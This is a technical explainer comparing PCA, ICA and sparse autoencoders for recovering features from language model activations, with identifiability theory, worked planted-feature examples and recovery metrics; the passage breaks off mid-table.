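# Comparing PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders on planted features and language model activations

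## What are PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders, and what is each meant to find?

Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are methods for breaking the internal activity of a neural network into simpler parts. Each takes a large sample of that activity and returns a list of directions. Researchers hope that some of these directions match things the network represents, such as a part of speech, a topic or the opening of a quotation.

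Statisticians developed PCA in the early twentieth century. ICA comes from signal processing, where the task was to separate mixed signals. SAEs descend from sparse coding, which neuroscientists in the 1990s applied to natural images and compared with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, SAEs became the standard tool after 2023, and PCA and ICA have mostly served as baselines for them. Researchers have used PCA to study networks for much longer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the practice to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed over a sentence.

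### Activations as sparse sums of features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector $x$, whose length is the dimension $d$. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in several early experiments, $d$ is 512 in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

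Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates in the residual stream to mean anything, because nothing in the network's computation favours those axes over a rotated set.

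So researchers look for directions instead. The hypothesis behind most of this work, in the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give it, is that every activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x = \sum_j a_j\, g_j .$$

Here $g_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how much of that feature is present on this token. The sum is sparse, meaning nearly all the $a_j$ are zero on any one token. For example, a feature for legal language has $a_j = 0$ on the tokens of a recipe.

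This is an assumption about networks, and probably only partly true. Barez and colleagues support it with evidence from linear probes (simple classifiers that read a concept from the activation vector) and from steering, where adding a fixed direction to the activations changes the output predictably. They also list evidence against it, such as representations that spread over several interacting subspaces or depend on nonlinear transformations. They conclude that the linear picture is a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

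The formula allows more than $d$ features. Superposition is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Only $d$ directions can be mutually orthogonal, so the feature directions must then overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in very small networks, which they trained to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the others, much as PCA would. They then added a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, at the output. When the features were always active, the network still kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, along directions that were no longer orthogonal.

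Features whose directions are not orthogonal interfere with each other. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.1 and one feature is active at strength 5, projecting onto the other direction gives 0.5 even when the other feature is absent. Rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinearity with a suitable bias can remove small false readings like this one. When many features are active at once, the errors accumulate.

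Whether large language models are in superposition remains open. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, though they are often taken as evidence of it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though the example involves no superposition.

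### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from the covariance matrix of $n$ activation vectors with mean $\mu$,

$$C = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top ,$$

and returns its eigenvectors, the directions $u_k$ for which $C u_k = \lambda_k u_k$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $u_k$. The top eigenvector is the direction along which the activations vary most, the next one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on down to the last of at most $d$ directions. Keeping the top $k$ of them also gives the smallest squared reconstruction error that any $k$ directions can achieve, which makes PCA the natural choice for compression. If two eigenvalues happen to be equal, the choice of axes within that plane is arbitrary.

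PCA finds the axes of greatest variation. These axes match the network's features only if the features are orthogonal and differ in variance.

### Independent component analysis

The textbook example of ICA is a room with three people talking and three microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. In a network, the voices correspond to the feature strengths $a_j$ and the recordings to the coordinates of $x$.

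The method has two stages after the mean has gone. Whitening multiplies the data by a matrix $K$ so that $z = K(x-\mu)$ has variance one in every direction and no correlations. A rotation $W$ then turns the whitened data so that each coordinate of

$$s = Wz, \qquad WW^\top = I,$$

has a distribution as far from a Gaussian, the bell curve, as possible. FastICA, the standard algorithm, updates $W$ step by step, and usually measures the departure from a Gaussian through the average of $\log\cosh s_j$. A more familiar yardstick is excess kurtosis,

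$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar s)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar s)^2\big]\big)^2} - 3 ,$$

which is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable that sits near its mean most of the time and occasionally takes an extreme value. A feature that is absent from most tokens behaves like that, which is the link between ICA and the sparse-sum hypothesis.

*Independent component analysis*, a review of ICA's theory, gives three conditions under which ICA is guaranteed to identify the sources, except for their signs, scales and order. The sources must be statistically independent, they must be non-Gaussian, and there must be exactly as many of them as there are observed coordinates, mixed by an invertible matrix. The condition on the number of sources is a problem if a network represents several times $d$ features in $d$-dimensional activations. Standard ICA returns at most $d$ components,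 so most of those features cannot have a component of their own.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and researchers train it to reproduce activation vectors from a few active hidden units. Those units are its latents. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes the latents and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

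The direction $d_i$ is a column of the decoder matrix, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are biases. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| .$$

The squared error term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 term penalises total latent activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Ideally the penalty would apply to L0, the number of active latents, but small changes to the weights don't change that number, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise, training could reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder directions to match, without increasing sparsity.

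An SAE can have any number of latents, which is its main structural difference from PCA and ICA. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. An SAE is meant to recover the whole dictionary of features $g_j$, even when the features are in superposition.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty pulls all active latents towards zero, including those that should be large. Most later designs replace the penalty.

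- The TopK SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) the budget of $k$ active latents is an average over a batch of inputs, which leaves more for complicated tokens and fewer for simple ones.
- A JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold, lets values above it through unchanged, and puts the count of active latents into the loss by means of an approximate gradient.
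- Matryoshka SAEs keep sparsity but organise it: *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the input from its own latents alone, and this produces a hierarchy from coarse to fine.

### Reading a feature and writing it

So far "the direction of a feature" has meant two different things. The writing direction, $g_j$ in the sparse sum, is the direction along which a feature adds to the activation vector. The reading direction is the one onto which we project $x$ to measure how much of the feature is present. The two are the same when all features are orthogonal and differ otherwise.

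Suppose $x = a_1g_1+a_2g_2$, where the features are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0.6,0.8)$. The dot product of $x$ with $g_1$ is $a_1+0.6\,a_2$, which mixes the two coefficients. The dot product with $r_1=(1,-0.75)$ is exactly $a_1$, because $r_1$ is perpendicular to $g_2$. But the cosine between $r_1$ and $g_1$ is only 0.8, so comparing $r_1$ with the true feature would underrate a method that had found it perfectly. When there are more features than dimensions, linear readouts alone cannot separate all of them, and a nonlinear step such as the ReLU in an SAE is also needed.

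In PCA, a component's reading and writing directions are the same because the components are orthogonal. For ICA, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) combines the whitening $K$ and the rotation $W$ into a reading map $R=WK$, and uses its pseudoinverse $D=R^\dagger$ as the writing map. The columns of $D$ need not be orthogonal even though $W$ is a rotation, because undoing the whitening stretches the space again. The paper uses $R$ to decide when a component is active, and $D$ to compare components with SAE directions and to intervene on the model.

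For each feature, an SAE has an encoder row that detects it and a decoder column that defines it. Bricken and colleagues learned the two as separate vectors, while Cunningham and colleagues tied them, using one vector for both. Cunningham and colleagues expected the two directions to be nearly the same, and tying also halves the memory needed and removes the question of which vector to interpret. Tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but they saw some loss on MLP activations, the outputs of a layer's block of neurons.

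### The three methods side by side

| | PCA | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most $d$, orthogonal | At most $d$, not necessarily orthogonal | Free choice, usually several times $d$ |
| Quantity optimised | Variance captured | Non-Gaussianity of whitened coordinates | Squared error plus a sparsity penalty or limit |
| Coordinates | Signed | Signed | Non-negative |
| Cost of fitting | One eigendecomposition | Iterative; 1 million activations per layer in Liu and Han | Gradient training; from millions to billions of activations per SAE |

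A principal or independent component can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another, so a person labeling it may have to describe both. An SAE latent is either zero or positive, so its label only has to describe the text that activates it.

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, is the usual comparison for training compute. Liu and Han cite 4 to 16 billion training tokens for each of its hundreds of SAEs, and a total of over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. That is at the high end, and it produced a large release covering many layers and sizes. Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their SAEs on about 7 million activations. More data does seem to help, however. Bricken and colleagues settled on 8 billion activations because the latents looked sharper and easier to interpret with more data.

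### Recovery, interpretability and faithfulness

Suppose one of these methods returns a direction. Whether it is a good one depends on which of three things one is asking.

Recovery means that a learned direction matches one of the true $g_j$. We can test this directly only on synthetic data, where the experimenter planted the features and can measure how closely the learned directions match them. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, and such a list may not exist. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

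A direction is interpretable if a person can look at the texts on which it is active, say what they have in common, and predict which other texts it will be active on. A true feature might not be interpretable, since a network need not divide up text the way a reader would.

Faithfulness concerns whether the model itself uses the direction. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the direction from the activations and observing how the output changes. Barez and colleagues ask for three results from such experiments: removing a feature removes the behaviour, activating it alone produces the behaviour, and other behaviours stay the same. They also complain that research in the field has paid more attention to making explanations understandable than to making them faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

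A direction can meet the criterion for recovery without meeting the one for faithfulness. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because they worried that a strong enough algorithm could find features in the activations that the network itself, with its much simpler machinery, could not access.

One latent found by Cunningham and colleagues gives decent evidence on interpretability and faithfulness but leaves recovery open. It is active mostly on apostrophes, which a person can see from a list of tokens. Removing it reduced the model's prediction of the letter "s" more than any other prediction, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". This evidence covers only a single latent, which the researchers chose as an example. They also found two other apostrophe latents, one for contractions like "we'll"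 and one for those like "don't", and the data don't show whether the network has one apostrophe feature or three.

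## Why can ICA and sparse autoencoders find features that PCA misses?

Which features a method can recover depends partly on which statistics of the activations it uses. PCA uses only variances and covariances. ICA also uses the shape of the distribution along each direction, and an SAE relies on few features being active at once. Two different sets of features can have exactly the same covariances, in which case PCA cannot distinguish them, however much data it has. Statisticians call a set of features identifiable if only that set could have produced the data, ignoring the order, sign and scale of the directions.

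### Two features at right angles

A simple example has two planted features, $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0,1)$. Each feature's coefficient $a_j$ is independently $+1$ with probability 0.05, $-1$ with probability 0.05, and 0 otherwise. In a scatter plot, most samples are at the origin, some are at one of four points on the axes, and a few are at the corners of a square, so the two features are easy to see by eye.

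PCA cannot find them. Each coefficient has mean zero and variance 0.1, so the covariance matrix is 0.1 times the identity. The variance along a direction at angle $\theta$ is

$$0.1\cos^2\theta + 0.1\sin^2\theta = 0.1 ,$$

whatever the angle. Every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. PCA software will still return two axes for a finite sample, but chance fluctuations determine them, and a fresh sample would probably give a different pair.

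The same ambiguity exists in any number of dimensions. Let $G$ be the matrix whose columns are the features, scaled so that every coefficient has variance one. If the coefficients are uncorrelated, the covariance is $C = GG^\top$. For any rotation $R$,

$$(GR)(GR)^\top = GRR^\top G^\top = GG^\top ,$$

so the features in $GR$ would have produced the same covariance matrix. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, objects to PCA on these grounds, since it is hard to attach meaning to one solution when others are equally valid. That is a little harsh. PCA's axes are unique whenever the eigenvalues differ, and the open question is whether they coincide with the features.

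PCA sometimes recovers the features. If $g_2$ is active half as often as $g_1$, so that $g_1$ has variance 0.1 and $g_2$ has variance 0.05, PCA returns both features exactly, with $g_1$ first. Orthogonal directions, uncorrelated coefficients and unequal variances are enough for this. The features don't have to be sparse, non-Gaussian or even independent.

PCA fails differently when features are not orthogonal. If $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0.6,0.8)$, each active with total probability 0.1 as before, the eigenvalues are 0.16 and 0.04. They are no longer tied, so the components are unique up to sign. But the top component is $(0.89, 0.45)$, midway between the two features, with a cosine of 0.89 with each. The other component has an absolute cosine of 0.45 with each. More data would not help, because PCA's estimates would converge to these same axes.

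### What the fourth moment adds

Go back to the two orthogonal features and measure excess kurtosis instead of variance. Along $g_1$ the fourth moment is 0.1 and the squared variance is 0.01, so excess kurtosis is $10-3=7$. At 45 degrees, the projection is $\pm 0.71$ when one feature is active, and either $\pm 1.41$ or 0 when both are. Its excess kurtosis is 3.5. For a general angle,

$$\kappa(\theta) = 7\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta),$$

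which has its peaks exactly on the features. A search for the rotation with the greatest kurtosis therefore finds them. The underlying reason is that adding independent variables together makes the result look more like a Gaussian, so the unmixed features are the least Gaussian directions available.

PCA and this version of ICA are closely related searches. *Free Component Analysis* (2019) writes both as looking for one direction after another at right angles to the earlier ones. PCA maximises the second cumulant, which is the variance. ICA maximises the absolute value of the fourth cumulant, which is excess kurtosis before division by the squared variance. (Cumulants are combinations of moments that simply add up when independent variables are summed.)

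The way the coordinates depend on each other also helps explain why ICA succeeds. At 45 degrees the two coordinates are uncorrelated, which is all that PCA requires. But whenever exactly one feature is active, they have the same absolute value, so you can work out the size of one from the other. This cannot happen with jointly Gaussian variables, because for them zero correlation implies independence, as Ridgeway points out. With sparse features, uncorrelated coordinates can still be mixtures of features.

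ICA can also recover features that are not orthogonal. Whitening the data from $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0.6,0.8)$ stretches the plane so that the two directions become orthogonal, because $KG$ is a rotation whenever $C=GG^\top$ and $KCK^\top=I$. ICA then finds this rotation by searching for high kurtosis, and undoing the stretch recovers $g_1$ and $g_2$.

ICA's guarantee for as many independent, non-Gaussian sources as coordinates dates to Pierre Comon's work in 1994. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives a slightly broader form, in which the data determine the mixing directions, up to order and scale, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. ICA can handle one Gaussian source because, once it has found the others, only that one remains. But rotating two Gaussian sources of equal variance into each other doesn't change the distribution.

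The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. Sparse features are not Gaussian, so a set of wrong axes that each mix several of them cannot have independent coordinates.

Identifiability in this sense depends on the whole distribution, but a given algorithm may use only part of it. A feature that takes the values $\pm 1$ with total probability $p$, and 0 otherwise, has excess kurtosis $1/p - 3$. That is 97 for $p=0.01$ but exactly zero for $p=1/3$, even though the feature is not Gaussian. The theorem still applies to two such features with $p=1/3$, but a search based on kurtosis could not find them because excess kurtosis is zero in every direction. Rare features are easy for ICA to find, given enough data to estimate the fourth moment. *Large Dimensional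 Independent Component Analysis* (2023) stresses that maximising the sample kurtosis works only as well as the sample kurtosis approximates the true one, and the rare, large values that make kurtosis high also make the estimate noisy.

### Sparsity and fourth powers

ICA optimizes for independent coordinates, while dictionary learning optimizes for sparse ones. When there are as many features as dimensions, the two objectives lead to nearly the same computation. The sparse unit vector $(1,0)$ has coordinates whose fourth powers sum to 1, while for the unit vector $(0.71, 0.71)$ the sum is 0.5. When the length is fixed, a large sum of fourth powers means that a few coordinates account for most of the vector's length.

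Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell^4$-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, turned this into a method for finding a whole dictionary at once. Their data come from $n$ orthogonal directions in $n$ dimensions. Each coefficient is zero with probability $1-\theta$ and otherwise a standard normal number. They look for the rotation $A$ that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the coordinates. Up to a constant factor, the expected value of that sum is

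$$(1-\theta)\,\lVert AD\rVert_4^4 + \theta n ,$$

where $D$ is the true dictionary and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_4^4$ adds up the fourth powers of a matrix's entries. For a rotation this quantity lies between 1 and $n$. It reaches $n$ only if every row has a single non-zero entry, which means that $A$ reads off the planted features one by one, perhaps in another order or with the sign flipped. The factor $1-\theta$ vanishes when every feature is always active. The coefficients are then Gaussian, and the objective is the same for all rotations.

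After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so excess kurtosis and the average fourth power differ only by a constant. For this reason, as Zhai and colleagues point out, their objective coincides with that of ICA on whitened data. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) concludes that algorithms for one problem can solve the other.

The two methods still rest on different assumptions. *Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell_p$-norm Maximization* (2020) argues that sparsity, more than independence, makes the orthogonal dictionary problem easier to optimise. This matters for language models because their features are surely not independent. For example, legal vocabulary and formal style tend to occur together. If sparsity is the main reason ICA works, it may tolerate a fair amount of dependence, though Comon's theorem no longer applies.

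### Three features in two dimensions

Now add a third feature without adding a dimension. Let the features lie on lines 60 degrees apart:

$$g_1=(1,0),\qquad g_2=\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad g_3=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

Each feature is $\pm1$ with total probability 0.1, as before. Three features in two dimensions is about the smallest possible case of superposition. The variance is 0.15 in every direction, so PCA again has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis depends on the sum $\cos^4\theta+\cos^4(\theta-60^\circ)+\cos^4(\theta-120^\circ)$, which equals 9/8 for every $\theta$. Excess kurtosis is therefore 3.5 in all directions, so a fourth-moment search can't identify the feature directions either.

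FastICA's usual $\log\cosh$ measure depends on all the even moments, so it is not completely insensitive here. The table compares the three measures. The last column uses projections rescaled to variance one, and the further a value is from the Gaussian's, the less Gaussian the direction.

| Direction | Variance | Excess kurtosis | Average of $\log\cosh$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features: along a feature | 0.10 | 7.0 | 0.247 |
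| Two features: midway between them | 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.299 |
| Three features: along a feature | 0.15 | 3.5 | 0.307 |
| Three features: midway between two of them | 0.15 | 3.5 | 0.299 |
| Any direction of a Gaussian | any | 0 | 0.375 |

With two features, $\log\cosh$ agrees with kurtosis and ranks the feature directions as the least Gaussian by a wide margin. With three, its scores differ only slightly between directions, and it ranks the directions midway between two feature lines as the least Gaussian. Each midway direction is at right angles to the third line, so a projection onto it mixes only two features, while a projection onto a feature line mixes all three. The midway direction therefore scores as less Gaussian, and a search for the least Gaussian direction ends there instead of at a feature.

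Standard ICA cannot recover all three features in this example, whatever measure it uses, because it returns only two axes. Whitening only rescales this plane, so the two axes are also at right angles, while the features are 60 degrees apart. If one axis lies along a feature, the other lies midway between the remaining two.

The features are easy to see in a scatter plot because they are sparse, even though neither the covariance nor the fourth moment identifies them. About 90% of the non-zero samples have a single active feature, so they lie exactly on one of the three lines along the planted directions. Some of the others do too, because $g_1+g_3=g_2$, which brings the total to about 95%. A dictionary of three directions that may use only one per sample can reproduce all of these samples if its directions are the planted ones. No other three lines through the origin contain as many samples.

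An ordinary SAE would need six latents for this, since its coefficients cannot be negative and each line needs one latent for either end.

### Overcomplete ICA

The standard ICA algorithm fails in the three-line example because it can find at most $d$ components and uses only a single summary of each direction. Wang and Seigal report an earlier result that, when sources outnumber observations and no source is Gaussian, the distribution of the data determines the mixing directions if and only if no two of them lie on the same line. The three planted features meet these conditions, so with unlimited data one could in principle recover them from independence alone.

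The methods that attempt this are known as overcomplete ICA. They generally work with cumulants of the whole data vector. If the sources are independent, the cumulant of order $r$ is a sum with one term for each feature:

$$\kappa_r(x) = \sum_j \lambda_j\, g_j^{\otimes r} .$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the $r$-th cumulant of the coefficient $a_j$, and $g_j^{\otimes r}$ is an array with $r$ indices whose entries are products of the entries of $g_j$. For $r=2$ the sum is the covariance matrix, which has infinitely many decompositions into such terms. For $r=4$ the decomposition is often unique, even with more terms than dimensions, and each term corresponds to a feature.

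How many features this can handle depends on the method. The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) recovers the matrices $g_jg_j^\top$ instead of the directions $g_j$. It requires these matrices to be linearly independent, which limits it to $d(d+1)/2$ features. For $d=512$ that is 131,328, about the size of the largest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained on a layer of 512 neurons. Even when the matrices are linearly independent, the fourth cumulant may not be enough to find the features. The three lines in the plane meet this requirement, but their fourth cumulant is the same in every direction, so rotating all three lines together would leave it unchanged. The lowest moment that varies with direction is the sixth, and it varies by less than 2%, so estimating the difference takes a great deal of data.

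The size of these arrays is also a problem. The full fourth cumulant of 512-dimensional activations has about 69 billion entries, and the sixth has about $1.8\times10^{16}$. Some algorithms avoid storing these arrays, but their size probably partly explains why standard ICA is the version people have tried on language models.

Noise adds to the problem, because a single Gaussian source can destroy identifiability when there are more sources than coordinates, though it is harmless when the numbers are equal. Wang and Seigal give an example with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, where the source along $(1,1)$ is Gaussian. They show that the same data could have come from $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$, with different independent sources and the Gaussian one along $(1,2)$. For typical directions, this happens only when the number of sources exceeds roughly $d(d-1)/2$, so high-dimensional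 activations can have many more sources than dimensions before the problem arises.

Wang and Seigal note that when there are more sources than observed variables, the mixing directions are not enough to determine the sources' values on a given sample. Even if overcomplete ICA recovered every direction perfectly, we would still need another criterion, usually sparsity, to determine which features are active on a particular token.

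Another way to find more than $d$ components is to keep the fourth-power objective, drop the requirement that the directions be orthogonal, and search for one direction at a time from many random starting points. Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning* that, with enough data and under fairly strict conditions, every local optimum of this search is close to a true feature. The features must together spread their variance evenly over all directions, and every pair must have an absolute cosine below 1/40. There can be at most three times as many features as dimensions, and this maximum ratio shrinks as the features overlap more.

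The three lines satisfy the variance condition but have cosines of 0.5. Random directions overlap much less in high dimensions, so the theorem is more relevant to neural networks than the example suggests. A small language model still can't meet the theorem's exact conditions, because any 1,536 directions in 512 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.036, which already exceeds 1/40. The search may well work outside those conditions, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

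### When a sparse dictionary is unique

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives the basic uniqueness result for sparse dictionaries. The argument is short when only one feature is active per sample, as in the three-line example. Suppose another dictionary of three directions also reproduces every such sample using one direction at a time. Then each planted feature is a multiple of some direction in the new dictionary. Two planted features cannot be multiples of the same direction, since they would then lie on one line. So the new dictionary consists of the planted features, reordered and rescaled.

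For samples with up to $k$ active features, the theorem requires the spark condition, which means that no activation vector has two different descriptions with at most $k$ active features each. In effect, any $2k$ of the features must be linearly independent. If the condition holds and the samples cover the combinations of features well enough, then every dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with $k$ active directions per sample is the true one. The coefficients don't have to be independent or have a distribution of a particular shape.

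The three lines fail the spark condition for $k=2$, because a sample at $g_2$ could come from feature 2 alone or from features 1 and 3 together. No method can tell which from that sample. Guessing feature 2 would usually be right, because single features are much more common than pairs.

The condition is easy to meet in higher dimensions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary satisfies it if $d$ is at least $2k$. With $k = 40$ active features, $d$ must be at least 80, well below the 768 dimensions here.

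Hillar and Sommer prove that $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ random samples suffice for $m$ features, with $k+1$ samples for each possible combination of $k$ active features. That is only $2m$ samples when $k=1$, but about $10^{98}$ for 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. The theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary, and practical algorithms succeed on planted data with far fewer. But no actual training run at this scale has enough samples for the theorem to guarantee its result.

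Garfinkle and Hillar also show that, if the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to it. They illustrate this by running FastICA on 64-dimensional data in which each data point combines 8 of 64 planted wave patterns. The recovered patterns become steadily less precise as the noise increases.

The other result covers dictionaries that are too large, which matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has. For example, suppose 900 features are arranged in a 30-by-30 grid, and the features in any one row or column can be active together. If 990 directions are fitted to this data, the theorem guarantees that they include at least 810 of the planted features, up to noise. The guarantee weakens as the number of extra directions grows, and it weakens faster if each feature takes part in more combinations. It would not apply to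 an SAE with several times too many latents.

All of these results show that if a sparse dictionary reproduces the data, it is the true one. SAEs do not meet that condition on real activations. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, left about 17% of the squared length of Pythia-160M's activations unexplained. A decent reconstruction also doesn't show that the theory's assumptions hold. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that an SAE can still reconstruct activations decently when the target features violate those assumptions. According to the review, extra latents supply candidate directions but don't establish that these are the model's features.

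### The best solution and the one training finds

The discussion so far concerns which dictionary is best under some objective, not whether an algorithm finds it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, defines full recovery by an SAE entirely in terms of the weights that minimise the loss, and this definition does not address whether gradient descent would find those weights.

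ICA has stronger guarantees here. With unlimited noiseless data from the right model, the kurtosis objective has no false local optima, according to *Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast* (2010), so a search that finds one component at a time can start anywhere. Proofs are harder for methods that find the entire rotation at once. Zhai and colleagues proved that the best rotation is close to the true dictionary in any number of dimensions, and that their algorithm converges very fast once it is near a solution. But their proof that it reaches a solution from any starting point covers only two dimensions. For larger problems they rely on simulations, which succeeded under a broad range of conditions.

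SAEs have an extra difficulty because they must learn both the dictionary and a quick way of computing which features are active. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat these as separate tasks. They prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot compute all the sparse codes correctly when two or more features may be active, even if a slower method could.

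The three lines show that an SAE can have exactly the right directions and still compute the wrong activations. Suppose an SAE has the true dictionary, and its latent for $g_1$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\,g_1\!\cdot x - 1)$. The latent correctly returns 1 on $g_1$ and 0 on $g_2$, but it returns 2 on $g_1+g_2$, where the right answer is 1. Other weights do not help. To return 1 on $g_1$, $g_1+g_2$ and $g_1-g_3$, the latent's weight vector would have to be orthogonal to both $g_2$ and $g_3$. These two span the plane, so the weights would be zero and the latent would return 1 on every sample, including those at the origin.

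Nelson and colleagues tested how much these obstacles matter by training the same SAE repeatedly from different random seeds. Their data contained 4,096 planted random directions in 768 dimensions, with positive and negative coefficients. If two runs return different dictionaries, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both runs could share the same error. After matching the directions from two runs, they found an average absolute cosine of only 0.61 for standard TopK SAEs and 0.94 for an otherwise identical SAE that allowed negative coefficients. Much of the standard SAE's failure therefore came from needing two latents for each signed feature, which left it with half as many as it needed. Adding an encoder that refines its output in five steps, together with a penalty on overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, raised the average to 0.999.

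On Pythia-160M activations, the effects of the changes did not add up in the same way. Standard TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81 between runs, and allowing negative coefficients raised it to 0.87. The version with the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs agreed less, at 0.80. Nelson and colleagues interpret this as a failure of optimisation, because the encoder is expressive enough to reconstruct well. That seems plausible but is hard to confirm. Real activations may also lack a unique sparse dictionary, in which case better optimisation would not make the runs agree.

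## How is recovery of planted features tested, and what did the first tests show?

Experiments with planted features nearly all follow the same steps:

1. Choose the dimension $d$ and the number of features $m$, and draw $m$ random unit vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$. These are the ground-truth features.
2. For each sample, draw the coefficients $a_j$. Most are zero, and the others get a random strength.
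3. Add up the active features to make a synthetic activation vector $x=\sum_j a_j g_j$, with or without some noise.
4. Fit PCA, ICA or an SAE to the vectors $x$ alone.
5. Compare the directions it returns with $g_1,\dots,g_m$.

The first two steps contain all the assumptions about what features are like, and changing those assumptions can make an easy test very hard. The last step needs a score, and two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of dictionaries in opposite orders.

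### Scoring a dictionary

Suppose a method returns $M$ unit directions $d_1,\dots,d_M$. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) looks up the closest learned direction for each planted feature and averages the cosines:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,\max_i\,\lvert d_i^\top g_j\rvert .$$

The score uses the absolute value because PCA and ICA return directions with an arbitrary sign. Papers on SAEs often leave it out, since a latent is never negative. The score is 1 if every feature has an exact copy in the dictionary, regardless of the order of the directions or how many others there are.

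MMCS lets one learned direction count as the closest match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rules this out by pairing directions and features one to one. The formula in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs on synthetic data, is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(M,m)}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\lvert d_i^\top g_j\rvert ,$$

where $P$ is the pairing that makes the sum as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds it.

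Two features in the plane illustrate the difference. They are 60 degrees apart, equally frequent and equally strong, and their coefficients are uncorrelated. PCA returns the line halfway between them and the line perpendicular to that. The halfway line is 30 degrees from each feature, a cosine of 0.87, and the perpendicular line has a cosine of 0.5 with each. The halfway line is the closest match for both features, so MMCS is 0.87 even though neither component is a feature. One-to-one matching must pair one of the features with the perpendicular line, which lowers the average to 0.68.

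Even a score of 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds, because in two dimensions every direction is fairly close to one of two perpendicular axes. For comparison, the table also gives the score for a perpendicular pair at a random angle.

| Directions compared with the two features | MMCS | MCC |
|---|---|---|
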